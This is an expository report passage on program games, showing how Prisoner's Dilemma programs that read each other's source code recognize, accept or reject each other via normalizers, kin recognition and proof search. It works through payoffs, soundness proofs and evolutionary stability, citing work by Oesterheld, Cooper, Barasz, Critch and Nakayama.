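| Defect, Defect | `return Defect` | Defect, Cooperate |

In the last row, for example, G defects against both, just as `return Defect` does. The rule then requires G to cooperate with `return Defect`, so G would no longer defect against both. This resembles the sentence "This sentence is false", which cannot consistently be true or false. No program can follow G's rule, even though it involves only two one-line test opponents.

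### Recursive definitions

Filan suggests building up a suitable class of test programs step by step. He calls these programs *impartial* and proposes that "if you act identically on impartial programs then you count as impartial". This sounds circular, but he adds that it may be an acceptable recursive definition if one simple program serves as the base case. Such a definition starts with cases that need no test, and each later step refers only to programs already admitted.

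Filan doesn't work the idea out, and his remark can be read in several ways. On one reading, a program is admitted if it makes the same moves as some admitted program against every program admitted so far. If the base case is `return Defect`, which defects against its own copy, then E and N are both admitted at the next step because they also defect against it. Admitting programs in steps prevents an endless regress, but the same choice of test programs remains. Before E becomes a test program, nothing distinguishes E and N from `return Defect`. Once E is a test program, E and N no longer match, because E cooperates with itself, while N defects against E.

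Oesterheld replies that his paper with Emery Cooper and Vincent Conitzer contains a recursive definition that tries to address some of these issues. It defines a class of *simulationist* programs, which use their opponents' source code only to run it. For two players, this amounts to calling a program simulationist if it uses the opponent's text only in simulated runs and every program it supplies as an input to such a run is either the opponent's program or itself simulationist.

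The program `return Defect` is simulationist because it doesn't use the opponent's text. A program that runs its opponent against `return Defect` and copies the resulting move is therefore simulationist too. So is a program that runs its opponent against that second program. The exact-match program is not simulationist, because it compares the texts directly.

Without the restriction on inputs, a program could check another program's text just by running it. Let K be a program that cooperates only with opponents that have one particular text, and let X be a program that runs its opponent on X and copies the move. Suppose a third program runs X on K. X then runs K on X, K compares X's text with the one it accepts, and X returns K's move. That move reveals whether X has the accepted text, although the third program never inspected X. Cooper and colleagues consider this contrary to the spirit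 of simulation.

They also construct a three-player case in which the loophole causes a bigger problem. Without the restriction, two programs that only run others could together respond differently to two versions of the third player's program, even if those versions gave the same output on every input. Cooper and colleagues call a program *behaviourist* if it never makes such a distinction.

The definition is still slightly circular. A program that runs its opponent on the program's own text is simulationist if the program it supplies as input is simulationist, but that input is the program itself. We could consistently answer either yes or no, as we could for P and P′. If we started from `return Defect` and added one program at a time, we would never reach it. Cooper and colleagues still include such programs, because the main programs in their paper run their opponents this way.

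They use the definition to study which payoffs simulationist programs can sustain in equilibrium, not to decide whether two programs are the same. Simulationist programs would be no better than plain ones as a set of test opponents. E and N each cooperate only with a program whose text matches their own, and neither is simulationist, so both defect against every simulationist program, as `return Defect` does.

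## Why do checkers with different normalizers reject each other?

A program that compares behavior by running its opponent may never finish, while the exact-match program rejects an opponent over a single space. A program avoids both problems if it uses a normalizer to convert its own text and its opponent's to a standard form, which removes differences in layout, and then compares the results. But two such programs with different normalizers usually defect against each other, even if one normalizer is just an improved version of the other.

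For any normalizer N, let P_N be a program that follows this rule:

```
P_N(q) = Cooperate    if N(q) = N(P_N)
         Defect       otherwise.
```

From here on, M and N stand for normalizers, not for the programs that had those names in the previous section.

The rule for P_N mentions P_N itself, as the rule for P did in the previous section. But P's rule referred to P's moves, which were still to be determined, whereas N(P_N) depends only on P_N's text. The recursion theorem therefore provides a program that follows the rule for P_N. Because N always finishes, this program reaches a move against every opponent.

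### Accepting one's own copy proves little

When P_N meets its own copy, it compares N(P_N) with N(P_N). These are the same text, so it cooperates. This holds for any N that always returns the same result for the same input.

P_N therefore accepts its own copies even if the normalizer N is useless. If N returns every text unchanged, P_N is the exact-match program, which accepts only its own text. If N returns an empty text for every input, all programs have the same standard form, so P_N cooperates with everyone, including `return Defect`.

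Running an exact-match program on its own text is still useful, because it reveals an out-of-date self-copy. But running P_N on its own text doesn't show which other programs it accepts. People who all use the same file could play thousands of games among themselves and see only cooperation. To find out whether P_M and P_N are compatible, someone has to run them on each other.

### A difference of one line

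Here is a program P_M whose normalizer removes comments and differences in spacing:

```
def normalize(text):
    text = delete_comments(text)
    text = standard_spacing(text)
    return text

def move(opponent_source):
    if normalize(opponent_source) == normalize(my_source):
        return Cooperate
    return Defect
```

Suppose the programming language provides the functions `delete_comments` and `standard_spacing`. `standard_spacing` deletes blank lines and reduces every gap between words or symbols to a standard width. Neither function changes text inside quotation marks.

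A second author notices that P_M treats two programs as different if one has a variable called `text` where the other has `source`. This author writes P_N, which has one more line in its normalizer:

```
def normalize(text):
    text = delete_comments(text)
    text = standard_spacing(text)
    text = rename_variables(text)
    return text
```

The new function renames variables to `v1`, `v2` and so on, in the order they first appear. The same variable gets the same new name everywhere. The `move` function is identical in both programs.

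Both normalizers are sound if programs in this language cannot look up their own text or the names of their own variables. The second condition matters for N. In Python, for example, a program could call `locals()` to get the names of its variables and choose its move based on them.

When P_M meets P_N, it removes comments and extra spacing from both texts. The line `text = rename_variables(text)` is neither a comment nor spacing, so it stays in M(P_N). M(P_M) has no such line, so P_M finds a difference and defects.

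When P_N meets P_M, it also renames the variables. The first function in N(P_M) is then

```
def normalize(v1):
    v1 = delete_comments(v1)
    v1 = standard_spacing(v1)
    return v1
```

and the first function in N(P_N) is

```
def normalize(v1):
    v1 = delete_comments(v1)
    v1 = standard_spacing(v1)
    v1 = rename_variables(v1)
    return v1
```

Renaming leaves the extra line in place, so P_N defects too. Each player gets 1, although two copies of either program would have gotten 3 each:

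| | Opponent is P_M | Opponent is P_N |
|---|---|---|
| **Move of P_M** | Cooperate | Defect |
| **Move of P_N** | Defect | Cooperate |

P_N does not accept every program that P_M accepts, even though N is more lenient than M. N starts with the same two steps as M, so any two texts that M treats as the same also count as the same for N. But each program compares its opponents with its own text, and the normalizer is part of that text. Changing the normalizer therefore changes both the method of comparison and the text that opponents have to match.

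P_M tolerates differences in the normalizer's code if M removes them. For example, P_M would still accept a copy of itself with a comment added to the definition of `normalize`. But M does not remove the extra line in P_N.

Programmers use similar procedures to find copied code. *Generalization of Variadic Structures with Binders* (2025) distinguishes several types of copies, called code clones. Type-1 clones differ only in whitespace, layout and comments, so M gives them the same standard form. Type-4 clones perform the same computation in different ways, and neither M nor N recognizes them in general. *Scalable Source Code Similarity Detection in Large Code Repositories* (2019) describes a normalizer that also replaces literal values, such as numbers, with fixed tokens. This helps in a search for similar code, but it makes the normalizer unsound, because `if 1 == 1` and `if 1 == 2` get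 the same form.

### Sound recognition is always returned

P_M and P_N reject each other. Such a program also cannot accept another that rejects it, provided its own normalizer is sound. The proof is worked out here from the definitions. Let M be any sound normalizer, and suppose that P_M accepts some program q.

1. By the rule for P_M, M(q) = M(P_M).
2. Since M is sound, q and P_M are behaviorally equivalent.
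3. P_M cooperates with P_M.
4. Since q makes the same moves as P_M, q cooperates with P_M too.

So P_M never cooperates with a program that defects against it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls a program with this property *unexploitable*. The proof assumes nothing about how q works, so Player 1 can submit P_M without knowing anything about the other program's normalizer, or even whether it has one.

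It also follows that two copies of P_M are in equilibrium, as two copies of E are. Every program that P_M accepts also cooperates, so none can score 4 against P_M. Any two programs that P_M accepts behave like P_M, so they accept each other and form an equilibrium too, even if their texts differ. The benefit of the normalizer is that P_M accepts infinitely many texts instead of the single text that E accepts.

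Let q be P_N, where N is also sound. If P_M accepts P_N, then P_N accepts P_M, by the proof above. The same proof with M and N swapped shows the converse. So the two programs either accept each other and cooperate, or reject each other and defect.

If P_N and P_M accept each other, they are behaviorally equivalent, so their acceptance sets (the opponents each cooperates with) are identical. Conversely, if their acceptance sets are identical, P_N accepts P_M because P_M accepts its own copy, and P_M accepts P_N for the same reason.

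The acceptance sets cannot partly overlap either. Suppose that P_M and P_N both accept some program r. Then r is behaviorally equivalent to P_M, because M is sound, and to P_N, because N is sound. P_M and P_N are therefore equivalent to each other and accept all the same programs. Two sound normalizers thus leave only two possibilities:

| | Acceptance sets | When P_M meets P_N |
|---|---|---|
| **P_M and P_N are equivalent** | identical | both cooperate |
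| **P_M and P_N are not equivalent** | nothing in common | both defect |

These programs therefore divide into separate groups, and each program accepts every member of its own group and no others. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of exact-match programs, or CliqueBots, to an "all-out war between incompatible cliques". Sound normalizers make the cliques larger, but programs in different cliques still reject each other.

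P_M and P_N are not equivalent, because P_M defects against P_N while P_N cooperates with P_N. No sound normalizer could therefore give them the same standard form. Their rejection of each other is thus not due to a missed equivalence, as it is when a normalizer that only deletes comments fails to match the programs A and B in the first section.

In the previous section, the programs P and P′ could consistently be equivalent or not, and their rule didn't determine which. Here, anyone can compute M(P_M) and M(P_N) from the programs' texts, find that they differ, and conclude that P_M defects. Normalizers remove the circularity, but the checkers that use them reject each other whenever the two standard forms differ.

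### Why an improved normalizer starts a new group

When an author improves P_M's normalizer to recognize more opponents, the new version cannot accept everything P_M accepts and more, provided both versions follow the rule for P_N and both normalizers are sound. The old acceptance set contains at least P_M, so the two sets would overlap without being identical, which the result above rules out. If the new version accepts even one opponent that P_M rejects, it must therefore reject P_M and every other program that P_M accepts.

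In the example, P_N accepts versions of itself with renamed variables, but it doesn't accept P_M, with or without renamed variables.

Changing a normalizer's code can make programs reject each other even if its output stays the same. Suppose someone rewrites `standard_spacing` in P_M to run twice as fast. The new normalizer gives the same result as M for every text, so the two are type-4 clones. But M removes only comments and spacing, so the old and new versions of P_M have different standard forms and reject each other. The same happens if P_M contains an unused line such as `version = "1.0"` and someone changes the number to 1.1. Changing a version number in a comment outside the embedded self-copy does no harm.

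Two programmers can therefore agree on what their normalizer should do and still write programs that reject each other. This is easy to miss because the name P_N refers to only one text. Nakayama observed that infinitely many programs satisfy the equation in the recursion theorem. Similarly, many texts follow the rule for P_N with the same N, each comparing opponents with its own standard form. Two of these texts accept each other only if N gives them the same standard form.

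Authors might hope to avoid repeated upgrades by finding the best possible normalizer and then leaving it alone. In a general-purpose language, no best sound normalizer exists. The argument, derived here, begins with any sound normalizer N. If N gave the same standard form to every pair of equivalent programs, comparing standard forms would decide equivalence, which Rice's theorem rules out. So there are two equivalent programs, p and q, with different standard forms. Define N* as follows:

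```
N*(x) = N(p)    if N(x) = N(q)
        N(x)    otherwise.
```

N* equates all the programs that N equates, and it also merges N's group containing p with N's group containing q. All the programs in the merged group behave alike, so N* is still sound. It is more lenient than N, and the same step can be repeated on N* and each later version without end.

The author of an improved program might add a special rule that accepts the old one:

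```
if M(opponent_source) == M(old_source):
    return Cooperate
```

Here `old_source` is the text of P_M. The new program now cooperates with P_M, but P_M still rejects it because the new program's text contains a different normalizer and an extra rule. The new program's player gets 0 and the old program's player gets 4. Barasz and colleagues mention the idea of giving a program a list of opponents to accept, and warn that its author should list only programs that would cooperate back. P_M does not cooperate back, and editing only the new program cannot change that.

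The proof shows that P_M accepts a program only if that program makes the same move as P_M against every possible opponent, including opponents that neither will ever meet. A new version that behaves differently in even one match therefore can't be compatible with P_M.

In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld says much later work on program games aims to find equilibria that don't depend on where the other program puts its spaces and semicolons. P_M comes close to this, at least for spaces. But he also thinks the outcome should still be good if someone changes a program in a reasonable, harmless way. P_M fails here, because switching to a faster normalizer seems harmless but leaves both players with a payoff of 1. Oesterheld adds that papers on program games usually leave this idea of robustness informal, partly because it is hard to specify which changes should count as harmless.

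### Reformatting a program that contains its own text

So far, `my_source` has stood for the program's own text, however the program obtains it. If the program reconstructs that text from an embedded copy of itself, even P_M can reject a version of itself that differs only in spacing.

The reason is that M leaves quotation marks and everything between them alone. It has to do this to be sound. Consider two programs that are identical except for one line:

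```
if opponent_source == "return Defect":
if opponent_source == "return  Defect":
```

The first line checks whether the opponent has one space after `return`, and the second checks whether it has two. If each line is followed by `return Cooperate`, the two programs accept different opponents. A normalizer that removed the extra space inside the quotation marks would treat the two programs as the same, although they behave differently.

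The quining version of P_M works like Q in the second section, except that it normalizes both texts before comparing them. Its embedded copy of itself therefore also includes the definition of `normalize`.

Suppose a programmer adds a space after the last `return`. Let P_code be the result if the programmer changes only the code, and P_both the result if the programmer also adds the space to the embedded self-copy.

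P_code differs from P_M only in spacing outside quotation marks, so M(P_code) = M(P_M), and P_M accepts P_code. P_code's self-copy is out of date, so it still reconstructs the old text, P_M. But it normalizes that text before comparing it, and the result, M(P_M), equals M(P_code). So P_code accepts both P_M and copies of itself.

P_both also has an extra space inside quotation marks. M does not remove this space, so M(P_both) differs from M(P_M), and P_M rejects P_both. P_both correctly reconstructs its own text and looks for opponents with the standard form M(P_both), so it rejects P_M in turn. The table, derived here, gives all nine combinations:

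| | Against P_M | Against P_code | Against P_both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **P_M** | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |
| **P_code** | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |
| **P_both** | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |

An exact-match program rejects its own copies if the programmer forgets to update its self-copy. Here forgetting does no harm, but updating both the code and the self-copy makes the program leave the old group and start a new one. Generating the program from the text with the @ sign, as the second section recommended, always updates both, so it also starts a new group.

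This also limits the benefit of deleting comments. If an author puts a comment in the text with the @ sign and then generates the program, the comment ends up in both the code and the quoted self-copy. M deletes it only from the code, so the program is incompatible with a version that has no comment.

One remedy is to store the self-copy in standard form. Let `text` be the program with an @ sign in the gap, as in the second section. The author now normalizes it before storing it:

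```
text.replace("@", repr(M(text)), 1)
```

The program's visible code can have any layout and comments, but its quoted self-copy has standard spacing and no comments. When the program runs, it fills the gap in the self-copy, and the resulting text may differ in layout from the actual source. This doesn't matter, because the program needs only its standard form, which is the same for both texts.

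Two authors who start with differently formatted versions of `text` now get the same M(text), so their programs contain identical self-copies. The code outside the quotation marks differs only in ways that M removes, so the finished programs have the same standard form and accept each other. This requires M to leave text already in standard form unchanged, as most normalizers do, and to treat the @ sign like any other symbol.

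The same fix works for N if the author stores N(text) instead. The self-copy then contains the variable names `v1`, `v2` and so on, regardless of the names the author chose in the visible code.

The other remedy is for the environment to give the program its source code, so that the program doesn't need to contain a copy of itself. Cooper and colleagues assume that every program always has access to its own source code. If someone adds a space to P_M, the new program receives source code that includes the space, deletes all spaces, and compares the result with its opponent's standard form, so the original and the reformatted version accept each other.

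However, such a normalizer is not sound if programs can read their own text, as the first section noted. For example, a program could cooperate if its text contains the comment `# friend` and defect otherwise. The proof that recognition is always returned used the soundness of M, so it may seem to fail here.

It still works because it doesn't need full soundness, only that every program with the standard form M(P_M) behaves like P_M. Any such program has the same instructions as P_M, apart from spacing and comments. Those instructions use the program's own text only by passing it to `normalize`, which always returns M(P_M), so they all make the same comparison and the same moves. M may be wrong about other pairs of programs, such as those that look for `# friend`, but this does not affect P_M's moves.

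With either remedy, P_M's own layout no longer matters, but P_M remains incompatible with P_N because P_N's normalizer still has the extra line, whether the program stores its text or receives it.

### Communities, languages and numbering schemes

Researchers have described several such incompatibilities, although their examples compare texts without a normalizer. Cooper and colleagues give the example of two CliqueBots from different communities. Each version cooperates with its own copies, so neither community would notice a problem as long as its members played only among themselves.

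*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives an example in which the exact-match program defects against a version of itself that differs only by a comment. A shared normalizer such as M can fix this, as long as the comment is not in the embedded self-copy.

In Critch's other example, two exact-match programs defect against each other because one is written in C++ and the other in Python. To cooperate, they would need a normalizer that translates both languages into a common form. Each program would need a version of the normalizer in its own language, and the two versions would also have to match after translation. The normalizer would be far longer than the few lines that compare texts and choose a move, so it would make up nearly all the text that has to match.

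Barasz and colleagues point out that two CliqueBots would also defect against each other if their programmers used different Gödel-numbering schemes, which are ways of encoding text as numbers. For example, one scheme might write each letter as its two-digit place in the alphabet, so "bad" becomes 020104. Another might use the three-digit codes that many computers use to store letters, so "bad" becomes 098097100. A program that compares these numbers would find them different, although they encode the same word.

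Oesterheld says in the interview that two players can sometimes avoid the problem if one shows the other a program beforehand and asks them to submit the same one. This is much harder if people write their programs independently, perhaps at different times, especially if the programs do more than play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Players who use a normalizer have to agree on fewer details, since differences in things like spacing and variable names no longer matter, but they also have to agree on the normalizer.

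### What incompatible versions cost

Incompatibility between versions lowers players' payoffs. Suppose a large population is divided equally among k incompatible versions, players meet in random pairs, and each version accepts only programs in its own group. The first section's calculation for n exact-match variants also applies to these groups, so each player's expected payoff is 1 + 2/k.

| Number of versions, k | Chance of meeting the same version | Expected payoff |
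|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3 |
| 2 | 50% | 2 |
| 5 | 20% | 1.4 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.2 |

Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points more than the 1 they would get from mutual defection. With two versions the expected gain is half as large, and with ten it is a tenth as large. But the expected payoff never falls below 1, so a player who uses one of these programs does no worse than an unconditional defector in the same population.

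If some versions are more common than others, players whose version makes up a share s of the population can expect 1 + 2s. The first players to upgrade therefore do worse than before. Suppose everyone uses P_M and 10% of the players switch to P_N. Those who switch can now expect 1.2 and the others 2.8, although all of them could expect 3 before. The average is 2.64. With only these two versions in use, a player gains by switching from P_M to P_N only once more than half of the population uses P_N, even if everyone agrees N is the better normalizer.

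N is more likely to spread if the population is already divided. Suppose that ten equally common versions of P_M differ only in their variable names. M treats them all as different, so each player can expect 1.2. If everyone switched to the same P_N, with its self-copy in standard form, players could still choose their own variable names and each would get 3. The first few to switch would lose, since hardly anyone they met would accept them and they could expect only about 1. But a player is better off switching once P_N is more common than the player's own version of P_M, which makes up at most 10% of the population, so P_N needs to reach only about a tenth of the population.

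## When does only one of two programs recognize the other?

Two checkers with sound normalizers either both cooperate or both defect. With other programs, one may cooperate while the other defects. This outcome is *one-sided recognition*. When program p meets program q, there are four possibilities:

| Does p accept q? | Does q accept p? | p's player gets | q's player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3 | 3 |
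| Yes | No | 0 | 4 |
| No | Yes | 4 | 0 |
| No | No | 1 | 1 |

When two programs reject each other, each player scores 2 points less than under mutual cooperation. When only one program recognizes the other, the player whose program cooperates scores 3 points less than under mutual cooperation, and the other player scores 1 point more. The player whose program cooperates would have done better with `return Defect`, which always scores at least 1.

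The proof that sound recognition is always returned used two facts about P_M. P_M compares other programs with itself, and every program it accepts behaves like the program P_M compares it with. If either fact does not hold, recognition can be one-sided.

### Comparing opponents with another program

A program may compare its opponents with a text that isn't its own. WrappedCliqueBot, or W for short, does this. It belongs to the version of the game in which the environment supplies each program's own text as the first input, so the exact-match program E begins with `ExactMatch(my_source, opponent_source):`. W contains a complete copy of E and works like this:

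```
Wrapped(my_source, opponent_source):
    return ExactMatch(E, opponent_source)
```

W ignores the text it receives as its own and runs E's comparison with E's text instead. W can store E's text as an ordinary quotation because E is a different, shorter program.

W compares its opponent's text with E's. When W meets E, the texts match and W cooperates. E compares its own text with W's, finds a difference and defects, so W's player gets 0 and E's player gets 4. When W meets its own copy, it finds that the copy's text differs from E's and defects.

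| | Opponent is E | Opponent is W |
|---|---|---|
| **Move of E** | Cooperate | Defect |
| **Move of W** | Cooperate | Defect |

The two rows are the same, and E and W both defect against every other program, so they make the same move against every opponent. But a player's payoff also depends on the opponent's move, and E chooses its move by looking at its opponent's text. Against E, a copy of E scores 3 and W scores 0.

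W comes from an online discussion about how to find out whether a program recognizes itself only by its text. One participant suggested making two disguised copies of the program and playing them against each other. If they defect, the program probably relies on its text. This test doesn't work if the environment gives each copy its own new text, which lets the copy notice the disguise. Another participant proposed the wrapper, which avoids this problem by always giving the program inside it the original text, but pointed out that the wrapper can still be detected. If E and W are given a false text as their first input, E accepts opponents with that false text, while W still accepts only E.

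A programmer can accidentally produce a program like W by updating only the code or only the self-copy. For example, the program R in the second section accepts only the old version Q, which rejects R.

A better normalizer doesn't help if the program still compares opponents with the wrong text. Suppose that p accepts q whenever N(q) = N(s), where N is sound and s is a stored program. Every program that p accepts then behaves like s, so it cooperates with p if and only if s does. The new version in the previous section has a rule for accepting the old P_M. Since P_M defects against the new version, so does every other program that this rule accepts.

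It is even possible to make this mistake with all self-comparing programs at once. Consider a program that cooperates with its own copy and otherwise runs the opponent's code on the opponent's text:

```
Imitate(opponent_source):
    if opponent_source == my_source:
        return Cooperate
    return run(opponent_source, opponent_source)
```

`Imitate` is meant to treat opponents by their own standards. It correctly defects against `return Defect`. But a self-comparing program cooperates with its own copy, so `Imitate` cooperates with E, E′, P_M and P_N, which all defect against it. `Imitate` tests whether its opponent cooperates with the opponent's own copy, but its player needs to know whether the opponent cooperates with `Imitate`.

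### A test that overlooks too much

One-sided recognition can also occur when a program does compare opponents with itself, if its normalizer is unsound. P_M and P_N in the previous section reject each other because of one line in the function `normalize`, although their `move` functions are identical. Their authors might decide that the details of the normalizer shouldn't matter and write a program that leaves them out of the comparison. Call this lenient program L:

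```
def normalize(text):
    text = delete_comments(text)
    text = standard_spacing(text)
    text = delete_body(text, "normalize")
    return text

def move(opponent_source):
    if normalize(opponent_source) == normalize(my_source):
        return Cooperate
    return Defect
```

The new function `delete_body` keeps the first line of `normalize` and deletes the instructions under it. We assume that the environment supplies `my_source`, because if L had to store a copy of itself, that copy would contain the instructions of `normalize` inside quotation marks, where `delete_body` would not delete them.

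L partly works as intended. Adding `rename_variables` to its normalizer, just before the line with `delete_body`, produces a different lenient program, and the two accept each other. They aren't behaviorally equivalent, since only the new one accepts opponents that use other variable names in `move`. So a program can accept an opponent that behaves differently and still get cooperation in return.

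Against P_M, leniency is costly. L deletes the instructions of `normalize` from both texts, finds that the rest is the same, and cooperates. P_M keeps those instructions. It finds a line with `delete_body` in L that it doesn't have itself, and defects. The following table, derived here, gives player 1's payoff first:

| | Player 2 submits L | Player 2 submits P_M |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 submits L** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
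| **Player 1 submits P_M** | 4, 0 | 3, 3 |

P_M scores higher than L whatever the opponent submits. It gets 4 instead of 3 against L, and 3 instead of 0 against P_M. In game theory terms, P_M *strictly dominates* L. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, players who both make the dominant choice get 1 point each. Here they get 3 each, as long as both choose the same strict program.

If one player submits P_M and the other submits P_N, each gets 1. L was supposed to solve this problem, but it accepts both programs and both reject it, so it scores 0 against either one. A player who expects to meet P_M or P_N does better with either of those programs than with L, even without knowing which one the opponent will submit.

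L is also vulnerable to programs written to exploit it. A player can take L's text and replace the instructions of `normalize` with an endless loop. L deletes the loop before comparing, so it cooperates. The altered program never reaches a move, which counts as defecting, and its player gets 4.

In a large population, strict programs spread from the start. Let s be the share of players who use P_M, let the rest use L, and suppose that players meet in random pairs. A player with L can expect 3(1 − s), and a player with P_M can expect 4(1 − s) + 3s, or 4 − s. P_M's lead is 1 + 2s, which is never less than 1 and grows as P_M spreads:

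| Share using P_M | Expected payoff with L | Expected payoff with P_M |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 3.1 |

Players who switch from L to P_M gain immediately, at the expense of those who don't, whereas the first players to upgrade from P_M to P_N in the previous section lost by switching.

### Kin-recognizing programs

Nakayama studies recognition using families of programs and finds that for each program that recognizes its family, another program cooperates with that family and gets nothing in return.

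For each program w, Nakayama defines a set of *descendants*, which includes w itself. All of them are behaviorally equivalent to w. The standard example is the set of programs made by adding idle instructions at the end of w. With two different idle instructions to choose from, w has two descendants with one added instruction, four with two, eight with three, and so on. The descendants have to meet three conditions:

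- A fixed procedure can decide whether one program is a descendant of another.
- A descendant's Gödel number is never smaller than its ancestor's.
- If two programs have a descendant in common, all the descendants of one are also descendants of the other.

Two programs are *kin* if they have an ancestor in common. A procedure can decide this too. A common ancestor can't have a larger number than either program, so the procedure only has to check the finitely many programs up to the smaller of the two numbers.

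Kinship is an equivalence relation, so it divides programs into separate families. Only the claim that kin of kin are kin needs some proof. Suppose that x and y have a common ancestor w, and that y and z have a common ancestor v. Then y descends from both w and v, so by the third condition either w has all of v's descendants or v has all of w's. The one that has all the other's descendants is a common ancestor of x and z.

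A *kin-recognizing program* cooperates with its kin and defects against all other programs. Such programs exist because kinship is decidable, and for any decidable relation, the recursion theorem provides a program x that cooperates with exactly the programs to which x bears that relation.

All of x's kin are also kin-recognizing programs. If y is kin to x, it behaves like x, so it cooperates with x's kin, which are also y's kin, and with no other program. The whole family therefore cooperates, and it can be infinitely large. If each program's only descendant is itself, the family has one member and x is an exact-match program.

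Kin-recognizing programs are the checkers of the previous section in another form. Let N(x) be the ancestor of x with the smallest number. The conditions on descendants imply that two programs are kin exactly when N gives the same result for both. So N works as a normalizer, and it is sound because kin behave alike. Recognition between kin-recognizing programs is therefore always mutual, and two such programs from different families defect against each other.

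### The program that sacrifices itself

By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide a property that depends only on what programs compute if some programs have it and others don't. Behaving like a given program x is such a property. A procedure can decide which programs are kin to x, so the kin of x can't be exactly the programs that behave like x. Any other decidable test also rejects some program that behaves like x or accepts one that doesn't.

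Kinship never makes the second mistake, so it must make the first. For every kin-recognizing program x there is a program z that behaves exactly like x but isn't kin to it. Nakayama shows what happens to z in three steps:

1. Since z behaves like x, it cooperates with x and all of x's kin.
2. Since z isn't kin to x, x defects against z.
3. Since x's kin behave like x, they defect against z too.

So z scores 0 against every member of the family, and every member scores 4 against z. Nakayama calls z *self-sacrificing* or *altruistic*. z doesn't even cooperate with its own copy, because it behaves like x, and x defects against z.

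The altruist z is always behaviorally equivalent to x, the program that rejects it, because z is defined to cooperate with exactly the programs that x cooperates with. Nobody could tell them apart by watching their moves against a series of opponents. They differ only in how x's family treats them, and the family decides by kinship, which depends on a program's text.

W is the exact-match program E's altruist, and R is Q's. Larger families have altruists of the same kind. Suppose P_M stores a copy of itself, and its author adds the unused line `version = "1.1"` to the code but not to the stored copy. The new program still compares opponents with the standard form of the old one, so it accepts P_M's whole group. M doesn't remove the unused line, so the whole group rejects the new program.

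Nakayama proves that z exists without constructing it. An explicit example, derived here, is a variant of the program V from the third section. For any kin-recognizing program x, let V defect against its own copy and otherwise make the same move as x.

Suppose that x cooperated with V. Then V would be kin to x and would behave like x, so V would cooperate with its own copy. But V defects against its own copy, so x must defect against V. Both programs therefore defect against V, and they agree on every other opponent by construction. This makes V behaviorally equivalent to x without being kin to it.

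Nakayama attributes the altruist to bounded rationality, since the altruist couldn't exist if x recognized every program that behaves like x. x's limitation does not come from a particularly crude test of kinship, because however far someone extends x's family, anyone can write a new V for the extended family, as long as all its members behave alike.

In the earlier paper on kinship recognition, Nakayama claims too broadly that an altruist should exist for any decidable equivalence relation. If the relation counts all programs as kin, x cooperates with everyone, and no program outside the family exists to serve as z. The argument works only if kin are behaviorally equivalent, as they are in the families Nakayama constructs.

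### Which programs survive in a population

Nakayama then compares how x and z would do in a population in which more successful programs become more common. The standard concept for this is an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, a program x that meets two conditions. No other program scores more against x than x does against itself, and if another program y scores equally well against x, then x scores more against y than y does against itself. If a few players in a population using x switch to another program, that program then won't last.

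The next table gives the row program's payoff in Nakayama's example, which adds `return Cooperate` and `return Defect` to x and z:

| | Against `return Cooperate` | Against `return Defect` | Against x | Against z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **`return Cooperate`** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **`return Defect`** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **x** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **z** | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

x scores 3 against itself, and every other program scores less against x, so x is evolutionarily stable. Against the altruist z, x scores 4 while another copy of z scores only 1, so x can invade a population of altruists.

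`return Defect` isn't stable either, although two copies of it are in equilibrium. Against `return Defect`, x scores 1, the same as `return Defect` does. But against a copy of x, x scores 3, while `return Defect` scores only 1. Once a few players use x, they do better than the defectors because they sometimes meet each other.

If the population also contains other members of x's family, x no longer meets the definition by itself. A relative y scores 3 against x, the same as x scores against itself, and x scores no more against y than y scores against itself. So y can become more common than x, but this does no harm because the two cooperate.

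Nakayama therefore applies a collective version of the concept to the whole family. Any two members must earn the same payoff and be in equilibrium with each other, and the family must resist outsiders as a single stable program does. The family meets these conditions because all its members defect against an outsider, so the outsider can score at most 1 against any of them, while they score 3 against each other.

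The altruist's disadvantage doesn't depend on how common it is. If a share s of the players use x and the rest use z, a player with x scores 3s + 4(1 − s), or 4 − s, on average. A player with z scores 1 − s, which is 3 points less. If no player uses x or any of its kin, z never cooperates with a program that defects against it, and in Nakayama's example it scores the same as `return Defect`.

Nakayama suggests that this would explain why unilateral self-sacrifice is rare in real life. The comparison is loose, because z defects against its own copies and cooperates only with programs that exploit it. People usually make sacrifices for someone closer to them than an exploiter.

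### A program that accepts every recognizer

Kin-recognizing programs from different families defect against each other. Nakayama asks whether a program could cooperate with kin-recognizing programs from every family. It would need a procedure for deciding whether any given program is kin-recognizing, and no such procedure exists.

Nakayama derives this from Rice's theorem, which doesn't apply here because it covers only properties that depend on behavior alone. Being a kin-recognizing program is not such a property, because V behaves exactly like x but isn't a kin-recognizing program. V is kin to itself, yet it defects against its own copy.

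The conclusion is still correct, and the following proof, worked out for this report, uses the recursion theorem. Suppose a procedure could decide which programs are kin-recognizing. Then some program e could apply the procedure to its own text, defect against everyone if the answer is yes, and cooperate with exactly its own kin if the answer is no.

- If e is a kin-recognizing program, it defects against everyone, including its own copy. No kin-recognizing program does that.
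- If e isn't a kin-recognizing program, it cooperates with exactly its own kin, which makes it one.

Both cases are impossible, so the procedure can't exist.

Even if it did exist, a program H that used it to accept all kin-recognizing programs would do badly. If H were kin to any kin-recognizing program, it would be one itself and would accept only its own family. Since H accepts programs from many families, it can't be kin to any of them. Every kin-recognizing program therefore defects against H, and H scores 0 against all the programs it accepts.

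## Can a proof of equivalence settle the circular question?

A program can search for a mathematical proof that its opponent behaves as it does. In the third section, either answer to whether P and P′ were equivalent was consistent, and running them did not show which was correct. If each program instead cooperates only when it finds a proof of equivalence, the only remaining answer is that they are equivalent, and both cooperate. But this works only if they search for proofs in suitably matching systems of axioms.

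### Peano arithmetic and Löb's theorem

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is a standard set of axioms for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, with addition, multiplication and proof by induction. A proof in PA is a finite text in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a program can check whether a given text is a proof. Gödel numbering encodes programs and proofs as numbers, which lets PA express statements about what a program does and about what PA itself can prove.

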